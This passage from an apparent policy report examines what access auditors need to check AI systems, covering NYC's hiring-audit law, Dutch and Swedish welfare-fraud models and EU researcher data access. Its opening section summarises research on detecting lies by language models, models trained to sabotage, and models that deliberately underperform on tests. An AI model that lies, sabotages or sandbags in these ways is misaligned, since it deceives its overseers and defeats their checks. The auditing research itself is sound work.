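Goyal and colleagues offer the most direct comparison so far. Their auditor is a small neural network that learns to perform one audit task, rather than a human or an agent. They varied how much of the target model the auditor could see, how many queries it had, and how large the auditor was, then measured how well it did with each combination.

In one task, the auditor had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

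gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

The researchers used 1,650 small models whose true gaps were known, on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors. Access to the models' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the outputs, and the auditor doesn't have enough of them.

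A standard calculation gives a sense of how many. Suppose a hiring tool invites 30% of one group to interview and 25% of another, and the auditor sends n applications from each. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / n)

With 100 applications per group, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so a five-point gap could not be distinguished from sampling error. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 610 applications per group, and calculating this does not require the model's weights.

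Access mattered much more when the company might be cheating. In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Its AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing) rose by 0.08 on average when it saw the model's raw score, and by another 0.11 or so when it saw all the hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. This kind of cheating is realistic if a company runs the tests on the auditor's behalf. An auditor of a public chatbot could also repeat some queries from an ordinary customer account and compare the responses, but that isn't possible with a hiring tool that only employers can use.

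The last task was to detect lies by four open language models. Access to one hidden layer, the one closest to the output, raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added at most 0.01. An auditor with one layer and 100 transcripts had a slightly higher AUROC (0.92) than one with no layers and 3,000 transcripts (0.90). So a company could give auditors most of the benefit without opening the whole model.

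The lie detectors worked poorly on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An investigator looking into a chatbot that misleads customers usually won't have thousands of labelled lies of the right kind. The lies in the training set also came from models with instructions to deceive in their system prompts. If a company put such instructions in a real product, reading the system prompt would be far simpler than training a lie detector.

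### What carries over to legal questions

These experiments used research models, and the planted behaviours were mostly things like flattery, favouritism or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. None of the experiments planted a legal violation in a commercial product, so applying the findings to law requires some judgement.

They are most useful for rules about conduct, such as whether a coding agent copies photographs without a licence or a hiring tool rejects one group more often. For these rules, the number of queries and the ability to vary the whole prompt seem to matter more than access to the weights. An investigator can change only the name on a rejected application and run it again, as Karvonen and colleagues did when they renamed the inputs of a function.

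Legal auditors also have an advantage over the *AuditBench* agent, which had to work out what was wrong with a model from scratch. Someone enforcing a discrimination or copyright rule already knows what behaviour to look for, but may not know what triggers it. Retraining access could help in that case. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can identify a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know its trigger, provided they have examples of the behaviour. The method is a proof of concept with unknown rates of false alarms and missed cases, so a court shouldn't put much weight on it yet.

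Most unlawful conduct by AI systems probably isn't concealed. The agents that used unlicensed photographs did so openly. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's auditing methods caught all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Concealed conduct is much harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that deliberately underperformed on tests classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once it could retrain them.

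Intent and knowledge concern people at the company. Cen and Alur point out that much of US law considers intent when deciding who is culpable. Activations may show that a model encodes an applicant's ethnicity, but not that an engineer intended this or that a manager knew about it. The training data in the Anthropic game is more relevant to intent, since documents written to teach a behaviour are evidence that somebody meant to teach it. When a behaviour arises by accident, there are no such documents, and an investigator would need internal test results and emails to find out whether the company noticed. None of the experiments tested how well auditors can find this kind of evidence.

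Questions about design fall in between. Around 2017, one of the formulas Facebook used to rank posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Outsiders could have measured how common angry posts were by using the site, but they would have needed the formula to trace them to a company decision, and the data scientists' findings to show what the company knew. The public learned about this from a whistleblower in 2021.

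White-box methods can offer only indirect evidence of whether a developer trained on a particular book. *idSCD* (2026) presents a white-box method for inferring which datasets a model learned from, and warns that in legal settings its results are statistical evidence, not definitive proof.

How much access an auditor needs also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. A system complies if g ≤ 0, where g is the measured quantity minus the legal limit, for example the gap in invitation rates minus a permitted gap of two points. If the auditor presumes compliance, they need enough evidence to reject g ≤ 0 before they can find a violation, so the company benefits from giving them as little evidence as possible. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company has to supply enough evidence to reject g > 0, so it benefits from giving more access.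 With 100 applications per group and a margin of error of 12 points, the hiring tool in the example above would pass under a presumption of compliance and fail under a presumption of non-compliance.

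## New York City's hiring law, which requires audits without a right of access

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires employers that screen job applicants with AI to have the software audited every year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law to create a system of independent audits for AI. The software can't fail the audit, because the law sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. The law also gives the auditor no right to examine the software or to demand data from the company that built it.

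### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or sort applicants for jobs or promotions. It applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

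An employer that uses such a tool must:

- have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit no more than a year before using it
- publish a summary on its website, including the number of applicants and the results for each group
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess

The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

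### The impact ratio and pooled data

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool lets through. Then

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The data can come from several employers that use the same tool. In this invented example, two employers pool their data:

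| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 475 of 1,000 (47.5%) | 0.95 |

Women applying to the small employer are half as likely as men to get through, but the employer can publish a ratio of 0.95. The rules allow this if the employer contributed its own data to the pool or has never used the tool before. The employers in the pool don't need to be hiring for similar jobs.

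For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had published audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to include results from the same analyses. This may be lawful, but readers often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own hiring an audit described.

Pooling employers' data is reasonable partly because a small employer may not have the hundreds of applications per group needed to detect a modest gap. Sharing an audit should also be cheaper. But the city did not require employers to publish their own figures next to the pooled ones, though it could have.

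For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. This can hide a disparity even without pooling. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

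### The four-fifths rule of thumb

Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so readers tend to use one from US federal guidelines, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Gerchick and colleagues stress that the rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

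The impact ratio doesn't settle whether an employer broke discrimination law, since an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose a case and one with 0.75 may have a lawful justification. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so it would not have reported that iTutorGroup's software automatically rejected older applicants, the subject of an EEOC case the company settled in 2023. That software might not need an audit at all, because the law covers only tools in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights, and an age limit that somebody typed in probably doesn't count.

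The city says Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on bad audit results. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reminds employers that discrimination law still applies, but it sends discrimination claims to a different city agency. A worked example in the city's rules shows a "culture fit" tool with an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144. A few people's scores can also change a ratio substantially. The example includes only 12 Asian women, and if two more of them had scored above the median, the ratio would have been about 0.56.

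### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers for the required audits in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask what the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

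The sample leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the 5% figure may not hold for employers such as warehouses or restaurants. A bigger problem is that a missing audit doesn't show that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may use one that it considers exempt, or may still be waiting for an auditor. It may also have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or have decided to break the law and withhold the results. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that post audits but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

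The problem arises because employers decide whether the law covers them. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring software. One gives the software's score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40%, so it must have the software audited. The other weights them equally and, on a plain reading of the rules, doesn't need an audit, because the score no longer outweighs every other factor. Applicants can't see the weights, and the law offers no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

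Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using AI hiring tools for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes others avoiding them. Nobody knows whether this reduced discrimination, because employers don't have to publish figures on their human recruiters.

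### The case for employers and vendors

Employers have a fairly good reason to dislike publishing their audit results. A company that posts an impact ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to every rejected applicant who might sue, as the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body had offered a safe harbour, which would protect employers that publish in good faith. They put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost much more. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that an employer risks less money by withholding a bad audit than by publishing it.

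Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell collection were below 0.8, although auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate the four-fifths rule. This discrepancy is consistent with selective publication but doesn't prove it. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit can contain dozens of ratios, many for small groups. Still, many employers evidently publish unfavorable results.

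Employers also can't calculate rates for applicants whose race or sex they don't know, and the city forbids them to fill the gaps by inference. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose n women applied, the tool selected s of them, and another x applicants didn't state their sex. If all x could be women, the true selection rate for women lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

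In a hypothetical case where n = 200, s = 90 and x = 50, the reported rate is 45%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 56%. If the rate for men is 50%, the reported impact ratio is 0.90, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.72. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst-case method to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest.

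In a letter that the City of New York published, one commenter on the draft rules objected to the ratio itself, arguing that a difference between groups isn't necessarily bias and that an auditor should also check whether the scores are valid. The objection is sensible, but addressing it would take a more thorough audit, which would cost employers more and require more access.

The same commenter asked how anyone could audit a new tool that has no applicants yet. The city responded by allowing "test data" but set no standards for it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so that audit provided no evidence about the hiring tool.

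### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city staff had identified one problem in a review of 32 companies, while state auditors identified at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

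Better access doesn't explain that difference. The city's reviewers hadn't followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives a fuller account. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and produced the overlapping HireVue ones. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results.

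All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The comparison therefore shows how carefully the city read the available reports, and provides no evidence about employers that published nothing. The state auditors had to look for leads on those employers in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints.

The city relied mostly on complaints from the public and received few. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even a working hotline would have limited value, because the city asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, and an applicant whose employer never sent a notice is unlikely to know either.

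The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and make more use of interviews, demonstrations of the tools and reviews of system documentation. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations that the state had found. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't very reassuring because the law makes such evidence hard to obtain.

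Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department's refusal to look for violations proactively predates his appointment, so it may not be current policy.

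### What auditors and outsiders could not demand

It isn't entirely clear how much the city could have demanded. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller believes the law permits proactive enforcement, and WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, though it discusses that power mainly in connection with consumer protection. The city probably could have done more than it did. But Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to file their audits with the city or to record why they consider a tool exempt. If they had to file that reasoning, an inspector could check it.

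The vendor usually holds the model and its training data, and the employer holds at least some records of what happened to applicants. Local Law 144 places no duty on the vendor and doesn't oblige the employer to give the auditor anything beyond what the required bias calculation needs. Groves and colleagues found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from both vendors and employers. Cen and Alur note that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The calculation needs only counts of applicants and results, so an auditor can complete a bias audit without running the tool.

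The employer or vendor also chooses and pays the auditor, who doesn't need the city's approval. The rules bar auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but a dissatisfied client can still hire a different auditor the next year. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, which may be because the auditor is lenient or because its clients don't publish the failures.

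Outsiders can recalculate the selection rates, because the summary has to include the counts. This check is useful, since some published rates didn't match the numbers in the same table, but outsiders can't verify the counts. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in question. Some employers and auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, and the researchers knew of no public archive kept by the city.

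To repeat the whole calculation for one employer, an outsider would need an anonymised record of each applicant's demographic group, score and outcome, along with the employer's cut-off. The employer and vendor could supply this data without disclosing the model's weights or source code.

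## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, audited with its training data

Freedom-of-information laws let people request records from public bodies, though usually not from private employers or software vendors. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a nonprofit investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 such requests in a dozen countries to find out how governments score welfare recipients for fraud. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over a working model. Lighthouse and its partner WIRED published their findings in March 2023.

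Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began using a machine learning model, originally built by the consulting firm Accenture, to choose which of them to investigate. The city suspended the model in 2021, so the journalists audited a system no longer in use.

### What the city released, withheld and leaked

Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that getting the material took nearly two years. The city first released the code that trained the model, the list of input variables with their relative importance, its own performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. It later released documents describing the variables, and eventually the model file. The city released the model file when it faced possible court action, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the Pulitzer Center's copy of the WIRED story.

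Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page with a chart of each variable, but the page's source code contained the real records behind the charts. The records had no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed the mistake, reported it to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete the data. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) notes that the public didn't get a full picture of the model until six years after it was deployed.

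The leaked records did not show which people investigators had found to have broken the rules, and the city refused to provide that information. Its absence limited what the journalists could conclude.

### How the model turned a record into a rank

The model used 315 variables about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood and the length of their last relationship. Fifty-four of them came from caseworkers' judgements. One variable recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

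The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree used the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, to assign a number. The training software built each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. To score someone, the model combined the numbers from all 500 trees and scaled the result to between 0 and 1. The city then ranked everyone by score and treated the top 10% as high-risk. It typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of the highest scorers a year.

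WIRED illustrated this with "Sara", a hypothetical single mother, and used a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam as the starting point. Anyone ranked above 27,000 is at risk of investigation.

| Change to the record | Places moved up | Resulting rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16,815 |
| Woman instead of man | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
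| Struggling to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

These ranks are estimates because the journalists didn't have the scores of all 30,000 recipients. They generated random scores with the average and spread the city had given them, and ranked Sara among those. The trees also combine traits, so the size of each step could depend on the order of the changes.

### Changing one trait and comparing groups

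Braun and colleagues ran two kinds of test. The first compared the real groups in the training data. Men and women pass this test if

P(high-risk | woman) = P(high-risk | man)

where P is the share of each group with a score in the top 10%.

In the second test, the journalists changed one trait and held everything else fixed. For gender, they made two copies of the data, one listing everyone as a man and one listing everyone as a woman, and ran both through the model. Any difference between a person's two scores had to come from the gender field. This test requires a working model and realistic records.

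The two tests sometimes gave different results. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but changing everyone's data to make them a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. Changing gender alone, by contrast, produced a difference of almost 0.02, although women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's. Women's other traits partly offset the effect of the gender field, so an auditor who saw only the scores would have underestimated it.

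Overall, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men. When the journalists changed the data so that everyone had poor Dutch, it flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when everyone had good Dutch. Age had the largest effect of any single variable, moving the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics.

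Changing traits artificially can create unlikely people, such as a pensioner with a toddler, and the model's scores for them may mean little. The journalists reduced this problem by identifying more than 130 dependencies between variables, so that, for example, no one was recorded as both childless and having two children. They also repeated the tests on artificial records and mostly got similar results.

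### What the training data added

The model's decision trees were trained on data from 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. Only 52 of them were under 27, compared with about 880 if the data had reflected the welfare population, even though being young raised scores more than any other factor. Auditors could not have found this shortage from the model file alone. It doesn't explain the whole age effect, because scores also fell with age among older people, but the youngest recipients' scores were based on very little data.

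About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with around 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city had found some of them through anonymous tips and themed checks, such as investigating all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The model may therefore have partly learned whom the city used to suspect. Because rule-breakers were overrepresented in the data, the journalists' cut-off for "high-risk" was higher than the real one, though they expected the differences between groups to be similar.

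According to the city's own documents, the model was 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If that refers to the share of checks that find something, about 32 in 100 would succeed instead of 21. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the work, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but the gain is still small for a system that profiles 30,000 people.

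### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under Dutch law, an algorithm discriminates directly if it explicitly uses a protected characteristic, such as gender, and no statutory exception applies, according to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' summary of research it commissioned (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*, 2026). The variable list that Rotterdam released in its first reply was therefore nearly enough to show a direct distinction by gender. Changing the gender field showed that gender also affected people's scores, and by how much.

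Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion particularly disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The model had no variable for ethnicity, but about 20 of its variables concerned language. Braun and colleagues cite an earlier finding by the Institute that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. They could measure only how language affected the scores, and did not measure how much more often the model flagged each ethnic group. The city refused to say how many of its recipients had a migration background, so the journalists relied on national figures, in which 51% of people on municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background.

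The full research report, Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, explains that comparing groups while holding some factors constant comes closest to the indirect discrimination test of the EU's highest court. Which factors to hold constant is a legal judgement. Holding everything else constant works well for isolating the effect of the gender field, but it would be a mistake when testing for indirect discrimination by origin, because it would also hold constant the language variables through which origin affects the score.

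An authority can defend an indirect distinction in court if the distinction serves a legitimate aim by means that are suitable, necessary and proportionate. Preventing wrongful payments is presumably a legitimate aim. The model's modest accuracy would count against its suitability, and necessity would be even harder to show because Rotterdam was already using random checks, which don't single anyone out. Dutch courts have no general numerical threshold like the 0.8 rule of thumb that readers apply to impact ratios in New York. Weerts stresses that no statistic can replace the court's own weighing of the case.

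The city could also argue that it flagged some groups more often because they broke the rules more often. The journalists couldn't test this because they didn't have the results of the investigations. Even those would have settled the question only partly, because a city usually knows the outcomes only for people it chose to investigate. The randomly selected cases would have been the most useful, but the journalists didn't know which ones those were.

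Some of the most striking findings may not fall under the equal treatment statutes. The Dutch law against age discrimination that Weerts describes covers work, and the Institute's list of protected characteristics doesn't include parenthood or poverty. The Dutch constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights have open-ended lists, so a claimant could try to rely on those.

### The city's response and the regulators

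Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions, although in 2021 a city councillor had still insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output". The city agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It had changed the model's variables four times before withdrawing it. The code it released included a test for over-represented groups that the city had never run, though its director of income said it had run similar tests.

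Outside criticism began before the journalists got the model. In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that a proxy variable for low literacy could bias the results. In July 2023 the Dutch data protection authority issued a warning about the city's use of algorithms to detect welfare fraud, as reported in PONT Data&Privacy's *AP slams municipality of Rotterdam for fraud detection* (2023).

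The city replied in a letter to its council, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023). It had paused work on a replacement model. It also argued that the audited model had never selected people for fraud investigations, only for a periodic interview about their benefits, and that people selected at random went through the same procedure. This doesn't answer the complaint about who gets selected. Weerts treats a check based on risk profiling as a disadvantage even if it leads to no penalty.

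The purpose of the interview could still affect how a court weighs the case. In Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), an expert commission concluded that cities may profile welfare recipients under strict conditions. It would allow more variables if the interviews focused more on helping people and less on suspicion. The commission's conclusions were advice, and no court seems to have ruled on whether Rotterdam's model was lawful.

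### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam released the code and documentation for its own model, Smart Check, as soon as the journalists asked in January 2023. The model scored new welfare applications and sent those scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. It used 15 variables, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background. Leaving these out avoided the most obvious form of direct discrimination, but did not prevent indirect discrimination.

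The city couldn't legally share applicants' records. It instead ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned the totals, including how many flags were correct, which Rotterdam had withheld. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
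|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second, in order to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. The measures are connected, because

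share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

For non-Dutch applicants, that is 0.5304 × 0.3333 ≈ 0.177. To lower this to 0.137, the city could flag only the non-Dutch applicants with the highest scores. But those flags would usually be right more often, which would widen the gap in the last row. A city generally can't equalise all four measures if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which is slightly too strong as a claim about every adjustment.

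Amsterdam retrained the model after changing how much weight each past case had. Among cases that needed investigating, the city gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among cases that didn't need investigating. This almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

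Between June and August 2023, the city tried the new version on all incoming applications. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem barely improved. A higher cut-off could have reduced investigations, but nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. In late November 2023, after spending hundreds of thousands of euros on the project, the city announced that it was shelving the pilot.

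The journalists had to trust the city's totals. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results when it repeated parts of its analysis.

### Sweden, where the agency refused

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency gave the journalists almost nothing. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes three years of rejected requests and two attempts in court. The agency argued that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection. It even refused to release information it had already published in its annual reports, calling it confidential.

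The journalists got data from a supervisory body, the ISF, which had studied one of the agency's models in 2018. The ISF released the dataset behind its report even though the agency had refused to release the same data. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, the dataset covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 of parents who had claimed benefits while caring for a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

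The random cases made it possible to compare the model's selections with how often people actually made mistakes. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistakes, it was about 2.4 times as likely to flag those with a foreign background as those with a Swedish background. But its flags were correct 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background, so, as in Amsterdam, which group looks worse off depends on the measure.

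These error figures are better than those from the Rotterdam investigation. But without the model or its list of variables, the journalists couldn't tell why the differences arose, or whether gender was an input. They could show unequal results, which is relevant to indirect discrimination, but couldn't test for direct discrimination. The dataset also came in a separate version for each characteristic, so they couldn't examine women with a foreign background as a group.

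The agency didn't dispute the analysis but argued that selection isn't a disadvantage because a human makes the final decision. The journalists also applied the agency's own equal treatment test to the 2017 data. Every group passed the test as a whole, but the test's first threshold was so loose that the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still met it.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, could make demands that the journalists could not. It opened an inquiry in June 2025. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the Lighthouse article and asked the agency to describe any AI system it used. The agency answered in September that it had stopped using the model about a month earlier. IMY closed the case that November without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*,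 2025). The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU AI Act (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*).

Other Swedish supervision may not fill the gap. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies, including this one, and found that they don't usually base their preventive work on an analysis of where their own decisions might discriminate. Many decisions by government agencies also fall outside the prohibitions in Sweden's Discrimination Act.

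### The privacy risk

Rotterdam had good reasons to withhold its training data. The model's variables covered people's mental health history, debts, relationships and living arrangements. A neighbour or former partner could recognise someone from such detailed records even with the names removed. The people in the data had not agreed to the city sharing it, and a leak could harm them even if the audit helped welfare recipients in general.

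Braun and colleagues moved the records to a secure location, restricted who could see them and decided to delete them after publication. They relied on exemptions for journalism in European data protection law, which other auditors might not be able to use. Privacy law also makes it harder for authorities to check their own systems, because they often can't use data on ethnicity. Weerts suggests that Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, could run some of these tests under strict conditions, so that authorities never have to hold the data.

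The journalists published artificial records that imitated the real ones so that others could repeat the Rotterdam tests. These records worked fairly well for tests that changed one trait at a time, and being a woman still raised the score. But when the journalists compared the groups in the artificial data, the model flagged men slightly more often than women, whereas in the real data it flagged women more often.

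## The EU Digital Services Act and data access for vetted researchers

The freedom-of-information laws that helped journalists investigate welfare algorithms rarely apply to private companies. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, gives outside researchers a right to access data held by some of the largest private companies. It is the most developed right of this kind, but regulators don't seem to have approved any applications for non-public data in about the first ten months after the procedure opened.

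The right covers only "very large" services, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. The European Commission designates each service individually and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

### Who can ask for what

Article 40 of the Act creates three routes to a company's data, and the first is only for regulators. They can demand the data they need to check whether a service complies with the Act and require the company to explain its algorithms. A regulator could therefore require a social network to explain why it shows certain job adverts mostly to men. New York's hiring law gives auditors no comparable right.

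The second route, Article 40(12), covers data that is publicly accessible on the service, such as public posts. Researchers need this route because they can't study millions of posts by scrolling through them. They apply directly to the company and don't need a university position. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and need it for research on "systemic risks" in the EU.

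The third route, Article 40(4), covers non-public data. Only people at research organisations can use it, and a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator must vet them first. If the coordinator approves the application, it orders the company to provide specific data.

It matters who decides whether researchers get data. For its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator and the coordinator for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, asked 116 researchers about their experience and plans. Of the 27 respondents who had used a company's own access programme, two received all the data they asked for, 16 received part of it and nine received none. That is a poor result, even though the survey spread through research networks and so may have attracted people with complaints.

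### An application from proposal to data

A delegated act, which is a supplementary regulation, sets out the detailed rules for non-public data. The Commission adopted it in July 2025, and it entered into force on 29 October 2025. As a hypothetical example, a sociologist at a Belgian university suspects that a social network's AI system for placing adverts shows well-paid jobs to men more often than to women. The network has its EU base in Ireland.

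The researcher first has to show that she is eligible. Her university counts as a research organisation, and she must disclose who funds the project, show that she is independent of commercial interests and promise to make her results available to the public free of charge. A consultant working for a rejected job applicant's lawyer would probably fail at this stage.

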